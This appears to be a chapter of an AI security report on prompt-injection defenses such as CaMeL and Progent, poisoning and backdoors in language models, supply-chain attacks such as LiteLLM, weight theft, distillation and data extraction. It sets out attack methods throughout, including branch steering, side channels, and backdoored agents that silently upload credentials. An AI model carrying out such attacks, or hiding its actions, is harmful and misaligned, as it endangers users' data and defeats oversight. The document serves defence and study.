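An operator can assume that some injections will succeed and limit the damage they can do. The oldest way to do this is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) describes guidance from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute that applies this principle to agents. If an employee can't open a record, an agent working for that employee shouldn't be able to retrieve it, and software should enforce this before the record reaches the model. An instruction in the system prompt isn't enough, because someone can get the model to ignore it.

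This would not have prevented EchoLeak, which needed only the employee's own permissions. Rittenhouse and Johnson put more weight on a default-deny rule for tools, under which a program outside the model checks every tool call and refuses any that the operator's rules don't allow.

Some combinations of permissions are much more dangerous than others. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can then plant instructions in the content that make the agent send out private data. Meta turned this into a "Rule of Two", which says that an agent should have no more than two of three properties in any session without human approval. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* lists them as processing untrusted inputs, accessing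 sensitive systems and changing things outside the agent.

The water utility's assistant has all three, because it reads strangers' emails, has access to suppliers' correspondence and opens work orders. To follow the rule, the utility could have an employee approve the work orders. Or it could remove the assistant's access to confidential correspondence, but a stranger's email could still produce a false work order. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026), Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, considers the rule helpful for limiting damage but points to research in which attacks worked with only two of the properties present. He also describes attacks that a list of approved commands made easier, because the commands the attacker needed were already on it.

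### How CaMeL works

CaMeL is a more ambitious attempt to keep untrusted text from controlling an agent. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and other institutions introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its design in detail. Suppose an employee asks the utility's assistant to open a work order for the pump mentioned in a supplier's latest email.

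1. A "privileged" model reads the employee's request and none of the emails. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python: fetch the supplier's latest email, find the pump number, open a work order for that pump.
2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program and not a language model, carries out the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs the pump number, the interpreter gives the email to a separate "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value for the plan to use.
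4. The interpreter labels the value with its source and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that looks at the tool, the values going into it and their labels, and then allows or refuses the call.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the system doesn't forward it, because the plan has no such step and the quarantined model can't add one. Willison's earlier Dual LLM design separated the two models in the same way.

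The email can still make the quarantined model return the wrong pump number, so that the right tool acts on the wrong pump. CaMeL added the labels to deal with this. The number is labeled as coming from an outside email, and the utility's policy could block taking a pump out of service based on such a number or require the employee to confirm it.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) reports that an agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the injections CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. The protected agent used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

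### Attacks that CaMeL doesn't stop

CaMeL controls actions, so it does not stop an injection whose only effect is misleading text. If an email gets the assistant to tell a repair crew that a vibration alarm is harmless, the interpreter has no tool call to block. Debenedetti and colleagues deliberately left this problem out. The omission is serious for the water utility because the crew acts on what the assistant writes.

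CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so if an employee copies a stranger's text into the chat window, the privileged model receives it.

Information can also escape through side channels, which are clues in how a program behaves. If a plan stops with an error only when a secret has a certain value, an outsider who can tell that it stopped learns something about the secret. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated this type of leak and one other against their own system. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that timing differences can leak information even from a system with strong controls on data flow.

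### Usefulness, approvals and policies

The drop from 84% to 77% is modest, but AgentDojo suits CaMeL because the benchmark's tools have clear functions and most of its tasks let the agent plan ahead. An assistant can't plan ahead when an employee asks it to deal with the morning's emails, because the right steps depend on the emails' contents. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the field. Microsoft's FIDES is more flexible than CaMeL because its planning model chooses one action at a time. But the software hides the tools' results from that model, so tasks whose steps are set out in outside text remain difficult.

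*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model never sees the screen, so it must write a plan with branches for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo. The design kept at most 57% of the leading models' performance, although it improved the performance of some smaller models.

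It also allowed what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An attacker who buys an advertisement can make it look like a cookie notice, and the agent clicks on it because the plan includes a branch for dismissing cookie notices. The attacker adds no instruction, only a false result for a check that was already in the plan. CaMeL's policies help little here, because a click at a certain point on the screen has no fixed meaning for a policy to check. Foerster and colleagues tried two defenses, cross-checking the screen against the page's code and consulting a second model, and devised attacks to expose the weaknesses of both.

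When a task does require an agent to act on outside text, CaMeL asks the user for approval. People who see too many such requests stop reading them (approval fatigue), and an attacker can write the injection to make the request look routine. Rittenhouse and Johnson propose requiring approval only for actions with serious consequences, however confident the model is. The utility might require approval to take a pump out of service but not to schedule an inspection. This seems sensible, but there is little evidence on how many requests people can handle before they stop paying attention. Narisetty and colleagues want future tests to record how often each defence asks for approval.

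Somebody also has to write the policies. The vendor of an agent can't know which of the utility's pumps has no backup, and the utility's engineers may never have written a security policy. Mistakes are easy to make. In the deployed version of FIDES, for example, data counts as trusted if somebody forgets to label it. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society what AI security most needs, and frameworks for agents' permissions ranked third in importance.

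CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, can use a language model to turn a plain-language requirement, such as "never disconnect a computer without approval from the incident team", into a formal rule. It then checks the whole plan against the rule before the agent does anything. If the plan breaks the rule, the privileged model gets an explanation and tries again. CaMeL's own policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a requirement about the whole plan. CaMeLoT's check is deliberately cautious about loops and may reject some safe plans.

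Another system, Progent, has a language model write rules for each tool call and revise them as the task proceeds. This saves work but gives attackers a model to deceive. Narisetty and colleagues tested it with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on three groups of AgentDojo tasks. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An adaptive attack, which presented the harmful action as routine so that the rule-writing model would permit it, succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But Progent reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many calls to the model.

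That is encouraging compared with what Nasr and colleagues did to filters and training, but the evidence is weak. Narisetty and colleagues used a single handwritten template for the adaptive attack, and they suspect its gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. Their company develops security tools of this kind, and nobody has peer-reviewed the work. Narisetty and colleagues have not yet tested an attack that uses only actions the agent already has permission to take, which a competent attacker would probably try.

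Few companies could install a system like CaMeL today, even if they accepted its drawbacks. According to SC Media's article, published after April 2026, no mainstream software for running agents had adopted CaMeL or Dual LLM, and no version of CaMeL was ready for production use.

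## How are models and their software corrupted before use?

Defences such as CaMeL assume that the model and the programs around it are what their makers intended. CaMeL keeps strangers' emails away from its privileged model, but that model may have been trained on untrusted pages. An attacker can also tamper with a file or package before the operator installs it.

### How a trigger gets into a model

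A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger appears. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea in neural networks back to 2013. To plant one in a language model, an attacker writes documents in which the same behaviour always follows the trigger. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's next-token predictions. If the trigger appears nowhere else in the training data, no other text contradicts the pattern, so the model can learn it without getting worse at anything else.

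Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger. A trigger made of three consecutive tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could be any of 10^15 sequences. The trigger may also look normal. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of the current year in a system prompt, which a tester working the year before would never see. Researchers have built backdoors with triggers spread over several messages, and others that become active only when somebody fine-tunes the model.

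### 250 documents

Earlier research usually assumed that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model normally received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and ran every configuration three times, producing 72 models.

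The attack trained models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of a real document, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured success by the increase in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 after the trigger already meant noticeably damaged text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 were not enough for the attack to succeed.

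The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, which makes the poisoned share

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%,

or about one token in 620,000. In the smallest model's data the share was 0.0035%, about 22 times as high, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. At 11 trillion tokens, the amount that Vassilev and colleagues mention for a model with 520 billion parameters, it would be one token in 26 million. Souly and colleagues tested nothing close to that size.

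Anyone can publish 250 web pages, but a particular developer may not collect them or may filter them out. The experiment assumed that neither would happen.

### From gibberish to harmful actions

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. In a separate experiment, they planted a harmful behaviour through fine-tuning data, which an outsider would find harder to access. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the dataset, even when the clean data for the Llama model grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

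The study doesn't show that 250 web pages can make a finished commercial model do something dangerous. Souly and colleagues didn't put their poisoned models through the safety training that developers apply after pretraining. When they planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

Earlier work gave some reason to doubt that safety training would help. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave when they saw a cue such as a certain year, then tried to train the behaviour away. A range of safety-training methods failed, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). Training the model on hostile examples could even teach it to hide its trigger better, as Haselhorst, Flek and Mai note in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*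 (2026). But Anthropic's researchers controlled the training and added the backdoors after pretraining, so an outsider who could only post web pages might not have managed the same thing.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of poisoned web text, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's program. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest agent did this at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, which implies an average of at least 8% per try. The middle model reached 51.9% and the smallest 13.1%.

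In those tests, any file path containing a particular company's name triggered the attack, so a user's own request could set it off. When the trigger was a rare string in outside text, the largest agent's figure was only 10.5%. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

The main experiments used about 240 times as much poisoned text as Souly and colleagues, whose 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens. Some attacks on the largest agent still worked when the poisoned share fell to 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount Souly and colleagues used.

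In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a round of clean preference training disabled a backdoor that fine-tuning had planted in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but the same kind of training made almost no difference to Hu and colleagues' agents. Pretraining may embed a backdoor more deeply than fine-tuning does, though the two studies differ in other ways too. Commercial models are much larger than any of these and go through far more training after pretraining, so 92.7% is not an estimate of their risk.

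### Looking for a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Microsoft's scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It prompts a model to leak fragments of its training data, picks out suspicious phrases, and checks whether any of them changes the model's internal activity the way a trigger does. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate the backdoor.

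The scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned with backdoors that always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Backdoors with more varied output, such as insecure code, were harder to reconstruct. The scanner needs access to a model's weights, and Microsoft tested it only on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

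Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained themselves. Their method trains a second model, which they assume to be clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. It then looks for prompts on which the two models still differ. One of their test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The method ranked prompts related to this trigger near the top of a list of 518 groups, so a defender could have guessed what to investigate. The researchers had added some related prompts to the list by hand because they reasoned that any large collection would contain a few.

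Attempts to remove backdoors have had mixed results. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one fine-tuning procedure erased about 56% of them and that a further step removed almost all the rest. However, *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) warns that models that seem clean can keep traces an attacker can reactivate.

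### Models, files and add-ons from strangers

Attackers can publish a corrupted model themselves instead of tampering with someone else's training data, since anyone can upload weights to a public hub such as Hugging Face. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) note that users download fine-tuned models thousands of times with little scrutiny beyond their benchmark scores. They fine-tuned agents based on Alibaba's Qwen3 models to work normally until the system date reached 2026, and then to upload the user's credentials while doing the requested task. The agents uploaded the credentials on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and under the standard settings their replies never mentioned it. The larger poisoned models scored about the same as the original across 18 benchmarks.

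Planting this backdoor took more than 250 poisoned examples. In 161 training runs by Pallakonda and colleagues, none with fewer than 750 succeeded, so the number needed seems to depend on the behaviour being planted. A larger set of clean data gave no protection here either. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also misbehaved without the trigger, which makes them easier to catch.

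A model file can do damage as soon as somebody opens it. Many older files use pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects, and loading a pickle file can run code hidden inside it. The attacker then controls the computer, regardless of how the model itself behaves. Microsoft treats this as ordinary malware and recommends malware scanning as the first line of defence.

Add-ons for agents also run code on the user's computer. Even an honest supplier's add-on usually installs packages written by other people, and those packages install more. One company came across the LiteLLM attack this way.

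### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use models from many vendors through one interface. Developers install it an estimated 15 to 20 million times a week, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public repository where most of them get Python packages.

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. LiteLLM's developers believe the attackers got in by compromising Trivy, a security scanner used in their automated build process. The attackers stole a PyPI publishing token and used it to bypass the normal release process. Datadog Security Labs places the attack in a longer campaign that had already reached npm, the main repository for JavaScript packages, and the security company Checkmarx.

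The malware searched for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, encrypted what it found and sent it to the attackers. If the infected computer belonged to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run software together, the malware tried to read the cluster's secrets and install itself on every machine.

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the attack was discovered. An add-on in the code editor Cursor had installed LiteLLM on a company computer without being asked. The malware in version 1.82.8 ran every time a Python program started, and a bug made it keep launching copies of itself until the computer crashed. An engineer investigated with the help of Anthropic's Claude Code. Without the bug, the attack might have gone unnoticed for longer.

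FutureSearch alerted PyPI and emailed LiteLLM's maintainers. Someone then used the owner's account to close a public report on GitHub, which hosts LiteLLM's source code. Hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers very likely controlled the account.

PyPI received its first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and blocked the package 1 hour 12 minutes later. By then, users had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for only about 40 minutes, but that would mean PyPI blocked them before anyone reported them. PyPI's figure of about two and a half hours is more credible, since PyPI did the blocking.

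The clean-up took much longer. LiteLLM's maintainers removed the two versions, replaced their credentials, stopped new releases and hired the security company Mandiant. They compared earlier releases, back to version 1.78.0, with the public source code and found them clean. On 30 March they published version 1.83.0 using a rebuilt release process with more isolation between its stages. Uninstalling the package was not enough, so LiteLLM told users to replace every credential on an affected computer, and FutureSearch told them to look for programs that the malware had left behind.

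The best-known victim was Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It confirmed a breach, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that about four terabytes of data were exposed, possibly including the Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people, but these details come from court filings and the hackers' claims. Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). These reports describe stolen data, not altered training data. However, Souly and colleagues name outside contractors as a possible route for poisoning fine-tuning data, and an intruder at a company like Mercor would have a good opportunity to try it.

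### What each defence stops

Most of the available defences deal with tampered files and packages. They do much less about a backdoor that the model learned in training.

| Defence | Code hidden in a model file | Tampered package | Backdoor in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer file format | Prevents it | No effect | No effect |
| Signature | Reveals changes made after signing | Reveals an upload by someone without the key | No effect if the publisher signed a poisoned model |
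| Record of origin | Reveals a file from an unexpected source | Reveals a release from outside the usual build process | May name the training data, but not the poison in it |
| Bill of materials | Helps to find copies afterwards | Helps to find copies afterwards | Helps to find products that use a model known to be bad |
| Locked versions and waiting periods | Keep out recent changes | Keep out most short-lived attacks | No effect if the chosen version is poisoned |
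| Scanning | Catches known malware | Catches known malware, sometimes too late | Finds some backdoors, if the weights are available |

**Safer file formats.** The safetensors format stores a model's numbers and a short description of them, with no code that could run when the file is loaded. A download may still include separate program files, and running those exposes the user to the same risk. SilentCall would work just as well from a safetensors file because its backdoor is in the numbers.

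**Signatures.** A publisher signs a file with a secret key, and anyone can then check that the file hasn't changed since. A signature proves who published a model, but not that the model is uncorrupted, because the developer may unknowingly train it on poisoned web pages before signing it. Signing also fails if an attacker steals the key, which can easily happen when the key is kept in the same build system as everything else. LiteLLM now signs its Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software, but the attackers had tampered only with the PyPI packages.

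**Records of origin.** LiteLLM adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers for its packages. An approved build service uploads each release with a short-lived token, and PyPI can publish a record of where the release came from. The malicious versions had no matching release on GitHub, and such a record would have let software detect this automatically. It would not reveal malicious code that an attacker had inserted into the source or the build service. A record of a model's origin has a similar limit, since it can list the data sets but can't show that every page in them is safe.

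**Bills of materials.** A software bill of materials lists all the components of a product, and US law requires one for connected medical devices. Versions for AI also list models and data sets. Many organisations had LiteLLM only because some other package needed it, so a good list would have saved them a search, though it wouldn't have kept the malware out. The entry for a data set may include a checksum, a short code that changes if the data changes, but this can't reveal poisoning that happened before the checksum was computed.

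**Locked versions and waiting periods.** PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. A lock file makes the installer accept only a particular version with a particular checksum. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image escaped the attack because its developers had locked the versions of its components. PyPI also recommends refusing packages until they are, for example, three days old. The malicious versions were gone well before then. Waiting also delays security fixes, unless the operator makes an exception for them. Lock files and waiting periods are probably the water utility's cheapest precautions against another attack like this one.

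PyPI relies on outside researchers to scan packages, and people add 700 to 800 new projects every day. Scanners work best on known malware. They also need access to the systems they check, and that access made Trivy valuable to the attackers.

The utility can't scan its vendor's weights for backdoors, but it can check what the model does. Pallakonda and colleagues tested a monitor that inspects each tool call before it runs. A small classifier flags dangerous calls, and a language model then checks whether the user's request justifies them. The recommended version caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls. All the malicious calls used the same command, so the test is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle other attacks. A backdoored maintenance assistant might open a false work order, which would be hard for a monitor to detect because opening work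 orders is the assistant's job.

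## How are models and the data in them stolen?

An intruder or a dishonest employee can copy the weights of the water utility's rented model from the vendor's servers. A customer can query the model through its public interface and build an imitation from the answers. Other attackers want only the private text that the model learned in training or is processing for someone else.

### Copying the weights

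Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model would cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. The thief also escapes the monitoring and restrictions that apply to paying customers.

RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from government, security companies and AI developers. It lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine categories, and only five are specific to AI. Many of the 38 are familiar from other computer break-ins, such as unpatched software, stolen passwords and a forgotten copy on a poorly protected server. Others involve suppliers, bribed employees or job applicants sent by the attacker. Physical routes range from a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker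 control of a device to an armed break-in or a military takeover.

The experts rated how feasible each route would be for five classes of attacker. Eight routes were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest, so a developer that plans only for criminals could overlook them. They mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed about spies, side channels and physical access. RAND suspects that its ratings are too low for the strongest attackers, whose operations seldom become public.

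RAND then defines five security levels (SLs), one for each class of attacker. Each level includes every measure from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, a log of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
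| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Fewer people with access, interfaces that make copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

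Limiting the rate of outgoing data gives the security team time to notice a theft, because the weights of a leading model can occupy terabytes. At one megabyte per second, a single terabyte takes almost 12 days to copy. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would be extremely useful and hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and disruptive.

A model's weights are usually encrypted in storage, but an ordinary server has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder with enough control of the server can then read them from memory. Confidential computing keeps them encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. RAND considered it unready for production in mid-2024, but the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted in 2026 ranked it fourth in importance among priorities for AI security. They ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for weights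 eighth.

The higher security levels are very expensive and inconvenient. Researchers lose direct access to the models they work on, and faults on an isolated network may take longer to fix because staff can't connect outside devices to it. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a determined major power.

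### Which level do developers meet?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 11 companies whose safety policies cover weight security, but a policy doesn't show how well a company protects its weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading developers at roughly SL3, though this is one writer's judgement, not an audit. The commentary credits Anthropic with some measures closer to SL4, including allowing only approved programs to run and limiting outgoing data. However, Anthropic enforces the data limits in the network, while SL4 requires enforcing them in hardware.

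Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, gives no RAND level for its current protections. Anthropic hopes and expects to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". An earlier version of its policy counted criminals, corporate spies, employees, and governments using broad, untargeted methods among those attackers, but excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, which quotes that version, argues that corporate spies must include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and doubts that Anthropic could keep them out.

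Plans for stronger protection are less definite. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic's policy described a future standard that would protect weights from states, while Google DeepMind's planning stopped at SL4. The article also expresses doubt that any company was on schedule. According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy recommends SL4 for the industry, with protection against insiders, including the chief executive.

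In May 2026, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes, mainly to find out how much they would reduce productivity, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The prototypes did not include matching physical security, and the roadmap gives no figure for the reduction in productivity.

A developer also has to protect what its researchers know. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's levels to the techniques behind AI models. From 2012 to 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a stolen technique can save a rival years. A technique can also leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen, which limits on outgoing data would not prevent. The main defence is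 to let fewer people know the whole method, which restricts daily work more than locking up a file does.

### Why a theft of weights needs an early report

Once a thief has copied a model's weights, the developer can change passwords and close the intruder's route, but it can't take back the copy, switch it off, update it or restore restrictions that the thief has removed. By RAND's count, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

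A quick alarm may stop a transfer before it finishes. After that, limiting the damage depends mostly on other people, who must first know about the theft. For example, somebody who steals the vendor's model can test prompt injections on a private copy as often as necessary, with full view of its inner workings, and send the utility only the email that worked. If the vendor warns the utility in time, the utility can require an employee to approve every work order or disconnect the assistant from the mailbox.

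Investigators may need months to establish whether anyone took a copy of a model. This is a reason for developers to file a short report when they have good reason to suspect a theft, and to correct it later. The first report may have to be confidential, because it could be a false alarm and publishing it could alert an intruder who still has access. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that the law treat unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident".

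### Recovering exact parameters through the interface

Model extraction means reproducing all or part of a model by querying it and studying the answers. The attacker doesn't need to break into any system. In one version, the attacker calculates some of the model's actual weights.

The calculation works on the last layer of a language model. That layer takes an internal list of h numbers, x, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights, W, to give every token in the vocabulary a score:

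s = Wx.

The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while h may be only a few thousand. The lists of scores can vary in only h independent ways, however many questions the attacker asks. An attacker who collects more than h lists can therefore work out h, and then W, apart from an unknown choice of coordinates.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models with less than $20 of queries. This showed that the models' hidden dimensions, the number of values each layer passes to the next, were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries. The attack did not reveal the other layers, which would be needed to run a copy of the models.

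The attack needed detailed information about token scores, which customers could get through the interfaces of the time. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response, which hurt customers who used those features for legitimate work. The developer can't take back a layer that somebody has recovered, though the layer loses most of its value when the developer retires the model.

### Training a copy on the answers

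In distillation, the copier sends a model many prompts, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. This doesn't recover the original model's weights, and the new model may be worse at anything the prompts didn't cover. The training also requires computing power. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, so the dispute is about whether the copier had permission, not about the technique.

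In February 2026, three leading American developers disclosed large-scale copying, according to Just Security. OpenAI told a US House committee that employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detail. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These figures and the breakdown below are Anthropic's own.

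| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

In some prompts, the copiers asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gave them worked examples for training. In others, they had Claude grade answers so they could use the grades to train another model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

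Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It said it was highly confident in the results but did not publish the underlying records. Fortune (2026) reported the claims as allegations. Anthropic also used the disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported. It attributed much of the Chinese companies' recent progress to copying but did not measure how much the copied answers had improved any model.

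The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might exceed. One of RAND's SL3 measures limits how often a customer can use the same credentials to query a model, but a copier can spread the work over thousands of accounts. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixing the copiers' prompts with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

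Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts about one narrow skill. It also shares warning signs with other developers and checks more carefully who is opening certain kinds of account, including those for education and security research. These checks also inconvenience honest applicants. Anthropic is trying to make its models' answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers, but it has published no results.

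Banning copiers stops them from collecting more answers, but they keep the answers they already have and any model trained on them. Their copy becomes dated as the original improves, so catching a campaign early can still deny them much of the benefit.

### Drawing training data out of a model

A model can memorise passages from its training data and reproduce them word for word. Nasr, Carlini, Hayase and colleagues measured this in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They spent about $200 on queries that made ChatGPT depart from its usual conversational style, then compared its output with a large collection of web text. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages. The result applies to the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that ran ChatGPT at the time, not to current models.

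Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so developers can reduce memorisation with little effort by deleting duplicates. They can also block answers that match known training text, although a filter may miss a passage with small changes. To remove a passage from the weights reliably, developers may have to retrain the model without it, and retraining doesn't affect copies people have already made.

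In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to learn only whether it was in the training data. Models often assign a slightly higher probability to text they were trained on than to similar new text, so an unusually high probability suggests that the record was in the training data. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tested several such attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. In most settings, the attacks did barely better than guessing. Those models were trained on a very large dataset, and on most of it only about once. A small model that a hospital trains repeatedly on a few thousand patient records would probably be easier to attack.

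Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee against this. In its simplest form, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any training result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. It follows that

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate.

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of the records absent from the training data as present can correctly identify at most about 2.7% of those that are present. Developers achieve this guarantee by limiting each record's influence and adding noise during training, which makes the model less accurate and training more expensive. They have to do this before releasing the model, because later repairs can't undo what an attacker has already learned, such as that a certain person was in a study.

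### Leaked prompts and conversations

Vassilev and colleagues list prompt extraction and leaks from users' interactions separately from attacks on training data. In these cases, the stolen text is in the model's current input or in stored conversations, not in its weights. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tested 11 models in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2024) and found that simple requests could reveal hidden system prompts with high probability. A filter can check answers for the prompt's text, but it may miss a translation. It is safer and easier to keep passwords and other secrets out of the prompt. If the prompt then leaks, the operator can rewrite it and has little else to fix.

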